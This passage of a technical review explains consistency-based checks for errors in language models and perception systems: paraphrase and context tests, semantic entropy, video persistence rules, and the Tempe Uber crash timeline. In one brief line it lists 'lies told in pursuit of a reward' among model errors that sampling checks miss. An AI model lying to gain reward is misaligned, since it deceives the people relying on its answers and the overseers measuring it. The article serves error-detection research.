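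On average, 18% of the tests ended in a violation. The rate was 14% for GPT-4 and 21% for Hermes 2, but it varied much more between rules, from 0% to 80%. The 80% rate was for swapping two entities whose relation has a direction, such as parent and child. The swap should have reversed the model's answer, but usually it didn't. For symmetric relations, where the answer should have stayed the same, the violation rate was 6%.

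For one of the 36 relations, the researchers sent the same input twice. The outputs failed to match in 10% of tests, compared with 17% for paraphrases. Much of what looks like sensitivity to wording may therefore be ordinary variation between runs, or a fault in the comparison. Measuring the effect of wording requires unchanged inputs as a baseline.

This study found that about 62% of manually reviewed violations were real faults, the figure cited in the opening section. The reviewers took three violations from each combination of model, task and rule, so that the rules with the most violations wouldn't dominate. So the 62% is an average across rules, and the share among all violations could be quite different.

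The most common cause of false alarms was a transformation that changed the input too much or too little. In one case, a rule that introduces spelling mistakes turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into a question about the "apitpul" of Chile. In other cases, the comparison didn't recognise "unknown" and a similar reply as equivalent, or it treated "son" and "successor" as conflicting descriptions of Charles II's relation to Charles I, although both are right.

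Repeating a test doesn't remove false alarms caused by a bad transformation. If the transformed question has a different correct answer, even a perfect model will break the rule every time. The researchers reran each test that had produced a violation nine more times. Of the false alarms from bad transformations, 46% recurred in all ten runs, compared with 21% of the real faults they had identified by hand.

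The labels also show how many errors the rules missed. When the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, about 29% of answers to the original inputs were wrong, and a single test flagged only about a fifth of those.

### What meaning drift costs

Meaning drift is an unintended change of meaning in a paraphrase. Suppose 8% of paraphrases change the correct answer. A perfect model answers both versions correctly, so its answers differ on 8% of pairs, and the check flags all of those pairs.

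An imperfect model produces both real and false alarms. If it contradicts itself on 10% of the 920 sound pairs in a set of 1,000, it produces 92 real contradictions. The other 80 pairs can add up to 80 false alarms, and if they all do, about 53% of the alarms are real. For a better model that contradicts itself on only 2% of the sound pairs, about 18 of 98 alarms are real, or 19%. The same set of paraphrases therefore becomes less useful as models improve. Drift can also hide errors, because a model that gives the same answer to both versions passes even though one of its answers must be wrong.

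Using more paraphrases per question makes the problem worse if a single mismatch is enough to flag the question. If each of 20 paraphrases has an independent 2% chance of drifting in meaning, the check would flag a perfect model on 33% of questions.

This calculation is relevant to *The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight models on three benchmarks with about 20 rewordings per question. For 46% of the questions, on average, a model answered the original correctly but got at least one rewording wrong. A language model had checked that each rewording kept the same answer. It was supposed to accept "half an hour" for "30 minutes", for example, but reject "72 hours" for "8 days". When the researchers used other models to write the rewordings, check them and grade the answers, the 46% fell to as little as 34%, although the ranking of the eight models hardly changed.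 They didn't measure how well the checks agreed with human judgement.

One of the paper's examples may involve drift. The original problem gives the thickness of some books and asks for the total, which is 188 mm. A rewording turns the problem into a series of questions, and the model Phi-4 replied that it had too little information. The paper prints only parts of the rewording, and those parts contain no measurements, so Phi-4's reply may have been reasonable.

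### Validating a rule before trusting it

An easy first test is to apply the rule to cases with known answers. If the correct answers break the rule, it needs an exception or a tighter condition. *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example from YAML, a format for configuration files. A language model generated the plausible rule that spaces at the end of a file don't change its content. But they do in certain blocks of text, so a correct program broke the rule. The researchers used ChatGPT to repair the test, but the repair mostly covered cases like the examples they had given it, so the known cases should include unusual ones.

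People should also read a sample of the transformed inputs. For *InfiniteScienceGym* (2026), a benchmark of questions about scientific data, researchers inspected 50 paraphrases from each of three language models. At least 94% of each model's paraphrases were fluent, but only 96% of GPT-OSS 20B's, 78% of Qwen3 4B's and 62% of Gemma 3 27B's kept the original meaning. Fluency is therefore weak evidence that a paraphrase means the same thing as the original. Even the 96% is uncertain, because with two bad paraphrases out of 50, the true rate of bad paraphrases could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%.

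Reviewers need a precise instruction. In *Hallucination-R1* (2026), at least three people judged each of 500 question pairs. They accepted a paraphrase only if it didn't add, remove or change any important entity, relation or condition. They saw only the questions, so a model's answers couldn't influence them.

Another method uses the models' results to find suspicious paraphrases. If nearly every model answers the original correctly and the paraphrase incorrectly, the paraphrase may be at fault. *FormInv* (Thomas and Thomas, 2026) applied this idea to mathematical statements. Of 15 paraphrases that changed connecting words such as "if and only if", 47% were wrong. Thomas and Thomas also found bad paraphrases in 4 of 129 groups in the existing benchmark MathCheck. Removing these moved GPT-4o from second place to fourth among the models they compared.

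This method requires correct answers for the originals. It also misses a paraphrase whose meaning has drifted if the models answer it as they would the original. A sound but difficult paraphrase looks the same as a faulty one, since Thakur and colleagues found that different models tend to fail on the same kinds of rewording. Someone should therefore read the suspicious paraphrases before deleting them, because deleting the sound but difficult ones would make the models look more consistent than they are.

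### Results with validated paraphrases

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, combined several of these safeguards. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the paraphrases, and the researchers discarded any that shared too many words with the original. GPT-4.1 mini then judged whether each remaining paraphrase asked for exactly the same information. Finally, a smaller model tested whether each question's content followed from the other's (two-way entailment). Five people checked about 1,250 pairs and agreed with the automatic judgements on 92% to 98% of them, depending on the benchmark. Agreement was lowest on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

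The researchers tested 13 models on four benchmarks, with deliberate randomness in the answers turned off. They graded each answer as correct or incorrect, with a third grade on the factual benchmarks for declining to answer. Paraphrasing the questions usually changed average accuracy by less than five percentage points, but grades on individual questions were much less stable. On up to 23% of questions, the grade for the original wording differed from the most common grade across all wordings. In up to 48% of the sets of paraphrases, a model received at least two different grades.

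A stable average can hide these changes. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, the small model Qwen3 1.7B had an accuracy of 16.9% both for the original wording and for the most common grade, yet the two grades differed on 23% of questions. Gains and losses cancelled out, and some changes were only between a wrong answer and no answer.

To see whether meaning drift explained the results, Faghih and colleagues repeated the GSM8K analysis using only the paraphrases that a second, stronger model also accepted. Agreement with people rose to about 98%. With GPT-5 as the second judge, the share of questions with a mismatch stayed near 13% for GPT-3.5, but fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1 mini. They conclude that their findings don't depend on how strict the filter is. That is convincing for the weaker models, but for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini,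 a third to a half of the apparent instability disappeared. However, this change involves only about a dozen questions per model, and the stricter filter also left fewer paraphrases per question.

### Deciding whether two answers agree

Even with a sound rule, the tester must decide whether two outputs satisfy it. This is easy when the answer is a number, an option letter or one of a few fixed labels. Cho and colleagues found no false alarms from the comparison step in the task with only three possible answers. Free text is harder to compare, and there are four common methods for doing it.

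Exact matching usually ignores capitals and punctuation, but it still treats "JFK" and "John F. Kennedy" as different answers. *CulturalRiddles* (Nguyen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared automatic grading with tens of thousands of human judgements and found that exact matching rejected many valid answers and changed the ranking of the models.

Embedding similarity converts each text into a list of numbers and measures how close the lists are. Cho and colleagues treated two answers as equivalent if their similarity was 0.8 or higher and as different if it was below 0.4. But *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) points out that similarity is only a proxy for equivalence. For example, "The trial began on 3 May" and "The trial began on 5 May" are very similar sentences that give different answers.

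Two-way entailment requires each answer to imply the other. "She was born in Paris" implies "She was born in France", but not the reverse, so the answers don't count as equivalent. Whether they should depends on the question, since both are right if it asks for a country.

The fourth method is to ask a language model whether two answers are equivalent. In *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026), the judging model sees the question and both answers, and replies "yes" or "no". To sort many answers into groups, it compares each new answer with a single representative of every existing group. This saves time but assumes that two answers that both match a third also match each other. A judge might accept 100 and 105 as the same estimate, and also 105 and 110, but not 100 and 110, in which case the groups depend on which answer is the representative.

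If a judge marks equivalent answers as different, a check that requires matching answers gives a false alarm, and if it marks different answers as equivalent, the check misses a violation. These effects are reversed for a rule that requires different answers, such as negation.

Error rates depend on the material. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites about 94% accuracy for grouping short factual answers, and most of the mistakes were on wordy refusals. In *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026), two experts scored the agreement among the five answers in each of 100 lists. The language model's score matched theirs exactly on 66 lists and was within one point on 91.

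In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a language model judged GPT-4o's answers to legal questions by comparing them with official answers. The judge rejected 15% of the answers that people accepted, often because they were correct but incomplete, and accepted 3% of those that people rejected. If a judge with the same error rates compared a model's answers to paraphrased questions, and 8% of the paraphrases had drifted in meaning, it would flag about 22% of pairs even if the model answered every question correctly.

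Using several judges can reduce such errors if the judges don't share them. Faghih and colleagues used four models to grade factual answers and required at least three to agree. But one of the four was GPT-4.1 mini, which had also written and filtered the paraphrases and was one of the models they tested. A misinterpretation by this model could have affected every stage.

A tester can also repeat the comparison with a different method. *Anchor and Check* (2026) used exact matching for its main results, then ran two sets of factual questions again with an entailment model. If a conclusion holds under only one method, someone should read the pairs on which the methods disagree. Asking for a date, a number or a single name is often simpler because it leaves less to interpret.

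## Checking detections over time in video and sensor data

In video, the next frame comes a thirtieth of a second later and shows almost the same scene, so testers can use it as a related input without writing a paraphrase. They have to match outputs that describe the same object in different frames and allow for how the scene can really change between them.

### Writing a persistence rule

Kang and colleagues built a small programming library for rules of this kind. The user supplies three things:

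1. An identity function, which gives each output a name. Outputs with the same name should describe the same object.
2. A list of attributes that should stay the same for each name, such as the class of a vehicle.
3. A time T. Within any window of T seconds, an object may appear once or disappear once, but not both.

Suppose a traffic camera records 30 frames a second, and a detector finds a car in frames 1 to 10 except frame 6. Licence plates aren't legible in the video, so the identity function uses position and gives a box the same name as a recent box that it overlaps. The boxes in frames 5 and 7 therefore share a name. The car disappears at frame 6 and reappears at frame 7. These two transitions are a thirtieth of a second apart, which is a violation if T is one second. If the user writes a function for it, the library can also propose a correction, such as adding a box to frame 6 halfway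 between the boxes in frames 5 and 7.

Suppose the detector finds the vehicle in all ten frames but calls it a truck in frames 4 and 5 and a car in the other eight. There is no gap, but one name has two classes, so the attribute check fails. By default, the library proposes the most common value and changes the two truck labels to car. If the vehicle is really a truck, this replaces the only two correct labels with wrong ones.

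A tester could also write the identity function so that only boxes of the same class can share a name. The truck in frames 4 and 5 would then count as a new object, and the car would have a two-frame gap. The time limit would still catch the error, but anything computed from the vehicle's history, such as its speed, would restart at each change of class.

T sets the longest gap that the rule reports. With T at one second, the rule doesn't flag a car that the detector loses for two seconds. A larger T catches longer lapses but also flags more cars that were actually hidden behind something. The rule also needs a high enough frame rate. Kang and colleagues left the flicker rule out of their tests on NuScenes, a set of driving recordings, because its two frames a second were too few. A car crossing the view at 50 km/h moves less than half a metre between frames at 30 frames a second, but about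 7 metres at two frames a second. That is more than its own length, so its boxes may not overlap.

### Working out which frame is wrong

A gap in a track could mean that the detector missed an object in one frame or that it reported a false one in the others. Zolfaghari Bengar, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues (2019), in *Temporal Coherence for Active Learning in Videos*, used neighbouring frames to decide which. Their program tracks every detection forwards and backwards into nearby frames and records a possible miss wherever a tracked box matches no detection. It then labels every detection as true or false, and every possible miss as a real miss or an empty spot, choosing the labels with the lowest total penalty. Each label that overrules the detector adds one point to the penalty, as does each link between a place labelled as having an object and a place labelled as having none.

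Suppose the tracker reaches three frames in each direction. The car missing from frame 6 leaves one possible miss there, linked to six detections. Accepting the detector's output everywhere carries a penalty of 6, while declaring a miss in frame 6 carries a penalty of 1. A box that appears in only one frame leaves six possible misses around it. The penalty is 6 for accepting the box and leaving the neighbouring frames empty, 6 for declaring six misses, and only 1 for calling the box false. This calculation gives the wrong result if the detector repeats a mistake in most of the frames, because the correct output is then the exception.

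The researchers used these estimates to choose which frames people should label for training. The resulting detectors were more accurate than those trained on frames chosen by several other methods.

### Six rules in four applications

Kang and colleagues tried their library on television news, a traffic camera, self-driving cars and heart monitoring. The first four rules in the table compare outputs over time, and the other two compare outputs from a single moment. The last column breaks down the opening section's precision figures by rule, out of 50 inspected alarms each.

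| Application | Rule | Alarms with a wrong model output |
|---|---|---|
| Television news | A face that stays in place within a scene keeps its identity, gender and hair colour | 50 |
| Heart monitoring | The rhythm's class doesn't change and change back within 30 seconds | 50 |
| Traffic camera | A vehicle doesn't vanish and return | 48 |
| Traffic camera | A vehicle doesn't appear only briefly | 44 |
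| Traffic camera, driving | Three vehicle boxes don't overlap heavily | 50 |
| Driving | The camera and the laser scanner (lidar) find the same vehicles | 49 |

The television result may overstate how well the checks work. The research lab that supplied the footage already knew it was problematic, and when errors are common, most alarms will be real.

For flicker, the 94th-percentile confidence mentioned in the opening section reflects how confident the detector was when it did find the car. A missed car has no confidence score of its own, so the researchers used the average confidence of the boxes around the gap.

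The proposed corrections can also serve as training labels. Kang and colleagues retrained the traffic detector on 750 frames with a flicker and 250 random ones, without any human labels. Its mean average precision (mAP) rose from 34.4 to 49.9 on video from a different day. The same approach raised mAP on driving data from 10.6 to 14.1, and accuracy on heart rhythm data from 70.7% to 72.1%. The baseline traffic detector was trained on still photographs, so some of the gain on traffic video may have come from training on that camera's footage rather than from the corrections.

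The researchers measured recall only for errors in human labels, not for the models' errors. A labelling company had marked 469 objects in 1,000 random frames of the traffic video, 32 of them with the wrong class. A rule that the same object should keep the same label caught 4 of the 32, or 12.5%. The rule couldn't catch errors on objects that appeared in only one of the frames, as many may have, or errors that an annotator repeated every time.

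Tung, Goel and colleagues (2022), in *Why Accuracy Is Not Enough*, measured how often detectors flicker between adjacent frames, using labels that identify each object across frames. They counted an object as consistent if the detector found it in both frames or missed it in both, so a detector that found nothing would score 100%. For four common detectors, consistency ranged from 83.2% to 97.1%, depending on the detector and the video. A flicker rule can expose errors only among the remaining 3% to 17%.

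### Learning which values are plausible

Handwritten rules can catch only the mistakes their writers think of. *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (Kang, Arechiga and colleagues, 2022) describes Fixy, a program that instead learns what is normal from existing labels. The user names a few features, such as the volume of a box and its speed between frames, and Fixy estimates how likely each value is for each kind of object. It scores a track by averaging the logarithms of these likelihoods. In one example, a truck appears in two frames with volumes of 44.8 and 45.9 cubic metres and moves at 2 metres a second. The likelihoods of these values are 0.37, 0.39 and 0.21, so the score is −1.17. If the second box had the volume of a suitcase, the score would be far lower.

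A low score suggests that the detector made a mistake. A high score for an object with no human label suggests that the annotator missed it. In one 15-second scene, the researchers searched exhaustively and found 24 objects that the annotators had missed. Fixy's ten highest-ranked suggestions for each class included 18 of them, a recall of 75%.

To look for new detector errors, the researchers first removed everything that three of the 2020 rules had caught. Across five scenes, 82% of Fixy's top ten suggestions were real errors, compared with 42% of detections picked for borderline confidence. Many of the errors were tracks without gaps, whose boxes overlapped from frame to frame but in an unlikely way. The researchers again gave no recall figure for detector errors. Fixy also needs labels to learn from, although they can come from older recordings and contain some mistakes.

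### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. The timeline below comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

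| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
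| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Whenever the classification changed, the system stopped using the woman's earlier positions to predict her path. It then treated her as stationary or assumed that she would travel along a lane like a vehicle or bicycle. She was walking towards the car's lane, but until the last 1.5 seconds the system did not predict that she would be in the car's path.

The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but it was designed to suppress braking for the next second. Uber had added this delay because it feared false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. With 0.2 seconds left, the system sounded an alert and began a gradual slowdown. The car hit the woman at 39 miles an hour.

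A rule against two changes of class within one second would have raised an alarm at least 2.7 seconds before impact, when the car was about 50 metres away. The car was travelling at 20 metres a second and could have stopped in about 42 metres, since the system could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared and needed 1.4 seconds to build up to that. But the alarm would have shown only that a classification was wrong, not that someone was about to enter the lane, and a car that braked hard at every such alarm might stop constantly.

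The inconsistency was plain in the system's outputs, but the software reset the track each time it occurred. The software should have kept the positions and treated only the class as uncertain. Uber made this change after the crash, and in its simulation the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. The new software also accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, so the simulation doesn't show how much keeping the positions would have helped on its own.

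The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors.

### When the change is real

Passing traffic can leave a gap in a correct track, as in the opening section, or hide nearly all of it. The Fixy study includes a real motorcycle close to the test car that was visible for less than a second because other vehicles hid it. A rule with T at one second would treat it as a probable false detection. An internal audit had overlooked the motorcycle. A tester can ignore gaps where another box covers the spot, but the rule will then miss any real detection failures there.

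A scene cut replaces every object at once, so comparing detections across a cut can raise false alarms. For television news, Kang and colleagues compared faces only within a scene, using cuts the lab had already located. If the cut detector misses a cut, several false alarms may occur at the same frame, which makes the cause fairly easy to recognise.

Some attributes do change, as when a traffic light turns green or a pedestrian gets on a bicycle and becomes a cyclist. A heart rhythm can also change for less than 30 seconds. The heart-monitoring rule relies on a European guideline that requires at least 30 seconds of signal to diagnose atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm. An alarm therefore shows that the outputs don't fit the guideline, but the heart may really have changed rhythm.

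### What several frames add

Newer monitors score each frame while the detector is running. *PTC-IoU* (Geng, Kim and colleagues, 2026) calculates the score from the boxes and their confidences, so it needs no examples of failures for training. The score is the product of three numbers, which measure how far detections persist from the previous frame, how clearly each box matches a single earlier box, and how well its position fits its recent motion. Suppose the detector finds two cars in one frame, with confidences of 0.9 and 0.8, and only the first car in the next, with a confidence of 0.7. The frames share 0.7, and their combined confidence, counting the shared part once, is 1.7 + 0.7 − 0.7 = 1.7, so persistence is 0.7/1.7, or about 0.41.

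The researchers used the score to choose 30% of frames for a stronger detector to reprocess. On roadside video, average precision reached 0.680, compared with 0.670 for randomly chosen frames and 0.682 for the best trained monitors. On aerial video, where the camera moved quickly, it reached 0.214, compared with 0.184 for random frames and 0.231 for the best trained monitors. The hand-written score beat random selection in both settings but fell further behind the trained monitors when motion was hard to predict. Two successive frames with no detections get a perfect score, even if the detector missed the same car in both.

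Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, used human labels to find frames in which a lidar detector had missed at least one road user, then trained a monitor to recognise such frames from the detector's internal activity. The monitor could therefore learn to flag frames even when the detector misses the same object in every one, which a persistence rule can't do.

Using four frames instead of one raised the monitor's AUROC only from 0.686 to 0.704. With the threshold set to catch 95% of the bad frames, the share of good frames flagged fell from 81.8% to 75.9%. About 15% of the test frames were bad, so only about 18% of the alarms would be correct even with four frames. To catch 99% of the bad frames, the monitor would have to flag more than 90% of the good ones. In a version that used more of the detector's layers, AUROC was 0.679 with one frame, 0.694 with two and 0.697 with eight,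 so most of the improvement came from adding the second frame.

Comparisons over time also need earlier outputs to compare against. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) tested a monitor for a robot's control model that compared each new movement plan with the previous one. This check couldn't run at the first step and became informative only after about eight steps. By about the twelfth, it was among the best monitors, with AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.79, but little of the task remained. Comparing the plans produced from paraphrases of the same instruction gave a weak signal from the first step, with an AUROC of about 0.60. These results come from a single model.

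*Cumulative Consensus Score* (Manoharan, Yin and colleagues, 2025) compares the boxes that a detector draws on altered copies of one image. The method needs no failure labels or earlier frames, so it can check an image without waiting for more frames. It could also suit recordings whose frame rate is too low for a rule that flags detections flickering between frames.

### Scores that hide a local error

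Some video metrics compare whole frames and reduce the result to one number. In *PROVE*, Li, You and colleagues (2026) tested two of these on videos from which software had removed an object and filled in the background. One metric compares numerical summaries of adjacent frames, and the other compares their pixels. The researchers damaged good results by deleting frames, replacing frames with ones from other moments, or blurring the filled-in area. Both metrics' scores barely changed, and they sometimes improved as the damage increased.

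Li and colleagues attribute this to the small size of the edited area. An edit covering 2% of the picture changes at most 2% of the pixels. This explains the blurring well, but deleting or replacing a frame affects the whole picture. Averaging over many pairs of frames may have diluted those changes too.

Their alternative metric crops each pair of frames around the edited area and compares only the parts the software filled in. Its scores worsened steadily with all three kinds of damage. Without the cropping, the background dominated again and the metric lost much of its sensitivity.

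## Asking the same question again

A video camera supplies a new related input thirty times a second. For a written question, the easiest related input to produce is the same question again. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the second answer may differ from the first. A tester can also reword the question or add a sentence before it that shouldn't affect the answer. In each case the answers should match. The table lists the checks in order of how much they change the input.

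| Check | What changes | Typical score | Answers per question | Errors it can expose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | Only the random draws | Entropy over groups of answers | About 10 | Arbitrary answers |
| Paraphrase | The wording | Share of matching pairs | 10 to 20, plus the rewordings | Answers that depend on phrasing |
| Added context | The text before the question | Agreement between answers with and without the context | 60, plus 30 context sentences | Answers that depend on irrelevant text |

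### Sampling temperature

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score s for every possible next token and picks one with a probability proportional to e^(s/T), where T is the sampling temperature. The lower T is, the more probability goes to the token with the highest score.

Suppose an answer depends on a single token, and the model's first choice scores 2 points higher than its second, with all others scoring far lower.

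| Temperature | Probability of the first choice | Chance that ten answers include the second choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98% | 17% |
| 1 | 88% | 72% |
| 2 | 73% | 96% |

The scores are the same in every row, so a threshold set at one temperature won't suit another. At a temperature of 0, the model always takes the top token, so repeating the question reveals almost nothing. Raising the temperature produces more disagreement, but it also makes correct answers vary, and it doesn't help much with an error that the model strongly prefers. If the gap were 10 points instead of 2, ten answers at a temperature of 2 would include a different one only about 6% of the time.

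Researchers disagree about how much the sampling strategy matters. In their survey *Large Language Models Hallucination*, Alansari and Luqman (2025) describe checks based on repeated answers as highly dependent on it. Farquhar and colleagues didn't find their method particularly sensitive to it. They drew ten answers at a temperature of 1 and took the answer under test from a separate run at 0.1, where the model nearly always gives its most likely reply.

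### SelfCheckGPT

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) introduced an early check of this kind, which needs neither a reference source nor access to the model's internals. The tester requests several passages with the same prompt and compares each sentence of the first passage with the others. If the first version of a biography gives someone's birthplace as Leeds and the others say Hull, York and Leeds, that sentence has little support and is probably invented.

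The review *Hallucination Detection and Hallucination Mitigation* (2024) lists the ways the researchers compared the texts. They measured overlap in short word sequences or similarity of meaning, tested whether both texts gave the same answers to questions, used an entailment model, or prompted a language model to judge. Prompting worked best on their 238 test passages, which GPT-3 wrote, mostly about individual people. It also takes a lot of computation, because with ten extra passages and eight sentences to check, the judge has to make 80 comparisons.

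Scoring whole sentences has a drawback that the researchers acknowledge, since one sentence can contain both true and false statements.

### Semantic entropy

Farquhar and colleagues turned the idea into a single number for each question:

1. Sample ten answers to the same prompt.
2. Group the answers by meaning, using two-way entailment, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer to a question about France's capital.
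3. Find the probability p of each group. If the model's token probabilities aren't available, p is the group's share of the ten answers.
4. Compute the entropy, −Σ p ln p.

Suppose ten answers form groups of 7, 2 and 1, where answers in a group have the same meaning. The entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.80 nats, the unit for entropy computed with natural logarithms. Ten answers with the same meaning give 0, and ten with different meanings give 2.30. Entropy also depends on how the minority answers are spread. Groups of 7 and 3 give 0.61, while groups of 7, 1, 1 and 1 give 0.94, although self-consistency, the share of the most common answer, is 70% for both.

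Grouping takes more computation. Even if each answer is compared with only one member of each group, ten equivalent answers need 18 judgements of whether one implies the other, and ten different answers can need up to 90. Grouping can also go wrong. When asked for the launch date of a television service, a model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The program put these in separate groups and flagged the answer as unreliable, although the reference answer was 1998.

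The grouping still improves detection. Across 30 combinations of models and datasets, entropy calculated with the grouping had an average AUROC of 0.79 (the figure in the opening section), compared with 0.69 for entropy based on exact wording. A classifier that the researchers trained on labelled answers also averaged 0.69.

For longer texts, the method splits the passage into single claims. In the test, GPT-4 wrote biographies of 21 people, which contained 150 claims, 45 of them false. For each claim, a model wrote six questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three times. The claim's score is the average entropy over the six questions. That takes 20 calls per claim, or 3,000 for the whole set, before any grouping of the answers. Regenerating each sentence would take fewer calls, but the new sentence might describe the person's family instead of their career,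 and the check would count that change of subject as uncertainty. The method did better than asking GPT-4 directly whether each claim was likely to be true. Most of its errors came from poorly targeted questions.

### Which errors repeated sampling can find

Farquhar and colleagues claim to detect only what they call confabulations, answers that are wrong and arbitrary. An arbitrary answer changes with details that shouldn't matter, such as the random numbers used to pick tokens. For example, when asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes names the correct variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D. They exclude misconceptions learned from training data, lies told in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning, because these can produce the same wrong answer every time.

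The test data didn't separate these kinds of error, so the researchers counted every wrong answer and regard 0.79 as a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations. For finding errors of any kind, 0.79 is the relevant figure. The researchers also infer from the method's success that confabulations are a major part of all errors. That inference applies to the models they tested, from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, under conditions that encouraged guessing. Some datasets come with passages that contain the answers, and the researchers withheld these because the models made too few mistakes with them.

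### Rewording the question

A model can give the same wrong answer ten times to one wording of a question and the right answer ten times to another. Suppose it always answers "Chicago" to "Which city hosted the 1904 Olympics?" and always "St. Louis" to "Where did the 1904 Olympics take place?" The entropy of its answers is 0 for each wording, even though the two answers contradict each other.

To run a paraphrase check, the tester generates several rewordings of a question, confirms that they keep its meaning, asks each one once, and computes the share of answer pairs that match. If ten answers split 7, 2 and 1, then 21 + 1 = 22 of the 45 pairs match, a score of 0.49. Some mismatches come from chance, so to isolate the effect of wording, the tester can set the temperature to 0 or ask each wording several times.

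Rewording a question doesn't always detect errors better than repeating it, even though it should expose everything that repetition does and more. In the comparison below, paraphrasing scored slightly worse than repetition on all six benchmarks, which the researchers attribute to paraphrases drifting from the original meaning.

### Adding context that should not matter

Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, leave the question intact and put a short sentence in front of it. They call the resulting measure cross-contextual consistency, or C3. One of their examples reads: "Many tourists visited the ancient castle during the weekend." A word problem then gives the number of visitors to Buckingham Palace on two days, 317 and 295, and asks for the difference. The procedure has four steps:

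1. Sample 30 answers to the original question at a temperature of 1.
2. Have a model write 30 sentences of 5 to 15 words that are on the same topic but neither help nor contradict the answer. Discard sentences that are too similar to earlier ones.
3. Put each sentence before the question and sample one answer.
4. Compare the two sets of 30 answers.

For answers that either match or don't, the score is

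C3 = 1 − ½(a + b − 2c),

where a is the share of matching pairs among the original answers, b is the share among the answers with added context, and c is the share of matches between the two sets. Suppose all 30 original answers are 22, which is correct. With context, 21 answers are 22, six are 612 (the sum), and three are 32. Then a = 1, b = 0.52 and c = 0.70, so C3 is 0.94.

As a safeguard, the researchers compared the number of correct answers with and without the added sentences on one benchmark. The differences centred near zero for all 26 models, so the sentences didn't help or mislead the models on average, though an individual sentence could still do either.

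They ran 16 of the models on six benchmarks and the other ten on statistics questions only. The table gives the average AUROC over the 16 models. AUROC here measures how well a score separates questions a model usually gets right from those it usually gets wrong.

| Benchmark | C3 | Repeated sampling | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (arithmetic word problems) | 0.917 | 0.861 | 0.841 |
| FActScore (biographies) | 0.873 | 0.858 | 0.828 |
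| HumanEval (programming) | 0.847 | 0.812 | 0.778 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.823 | 0.792 | 0.773 |
| CommonsenseQA (multiple choice) | 0.722 | 0.643 | 0.634 |
| MMLU high school statistics (multiple choice) | 0.597 | 0.577 | 0.547 |

C3 has the highest average on every benchmark, though its lead over repeated sampling is never more than 0.08. The models' stated confidence had an AUROC between 0.49 and 0.54, close to guessing.

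The ranking is less certain than it looks because, on SVAMP, the paraphrase result is exactly 0.020 below the repeated-sampling result for all 16 models. Separate measurements would almost never differ by the same amount each time, so the paraphrase column needs checking before anyone relies on it.

The other problem is that the formula can give a guessing model the best possible score. If a model guesses and gives 60 different answers, a, b and c are all 0, and C3 is 1. The formula measures whether the mix of answers changes, so it scores steady guessing the same as certainty. SimpleQA questions produce a lot of guessing, yet Wu and colleagues report that the scores there roughly matched the models' low accuracy, which is hard to reconcile with the formula as printed. They also tried using c alone, which gives the guessing model a 0. Its AUROC on SimpleQA was 0.813, nearly as high as C3's,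 and it is the safer choice.

### Why the signal nearly vanishes on statistics questions

On the statistics questions, all three checks are only slightly better than guessing. Wu and colleagues attribute this to consistent errors, perhaps from shared misconceptions about statistics. These errors score as well as consistent right answers, which lowers the AUROC.

The answer format probably contributes. The prompt requires a single letter from A to D, so a model that can't answer the question correctly can still give the same letter each time, and even random guesses match a quarter of the time. On an open question, two guesses at a person's name or a date would seldom match. CommonsenseQA also requires a single letter and has the second-lowest results in the table.

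The prompt also leaves no room for working, and many statistics questions need a calculation. This can't be the whole explanation, because SVAMP has the highest AUROC and its prompt leaves no room for working either. But SVAMP answers are numbers, and a model that miscalculates can produce many different ones. Reordering the options would be a better test of the statistics questions.

The average also hides large differences between models. C3 reached an AUROC of 0.79 for Llama 3.1 405B and 0.75 for GPT-4.1, but only 0.49 for Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 nano. The check worked fairly well for some of the stronger models but was no better than chance for some of the weaker ones. Testers should measure how well it works on their own model and type of question before using it.

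### Cheaper versions

*Decoding Memories* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that repeated sampling typically takes 5 to 10 times as much computation as generating a single answer. Much of that work is redundant because the answers often begin with the same words. Ten answers to a question about Brazil's capital, for example, may nearly all start with "The capital of Brazil is". In answers from a small Llama 2 model, more than 70% of pairs shared an opening, and the shared openings made up over a quarter of all words.

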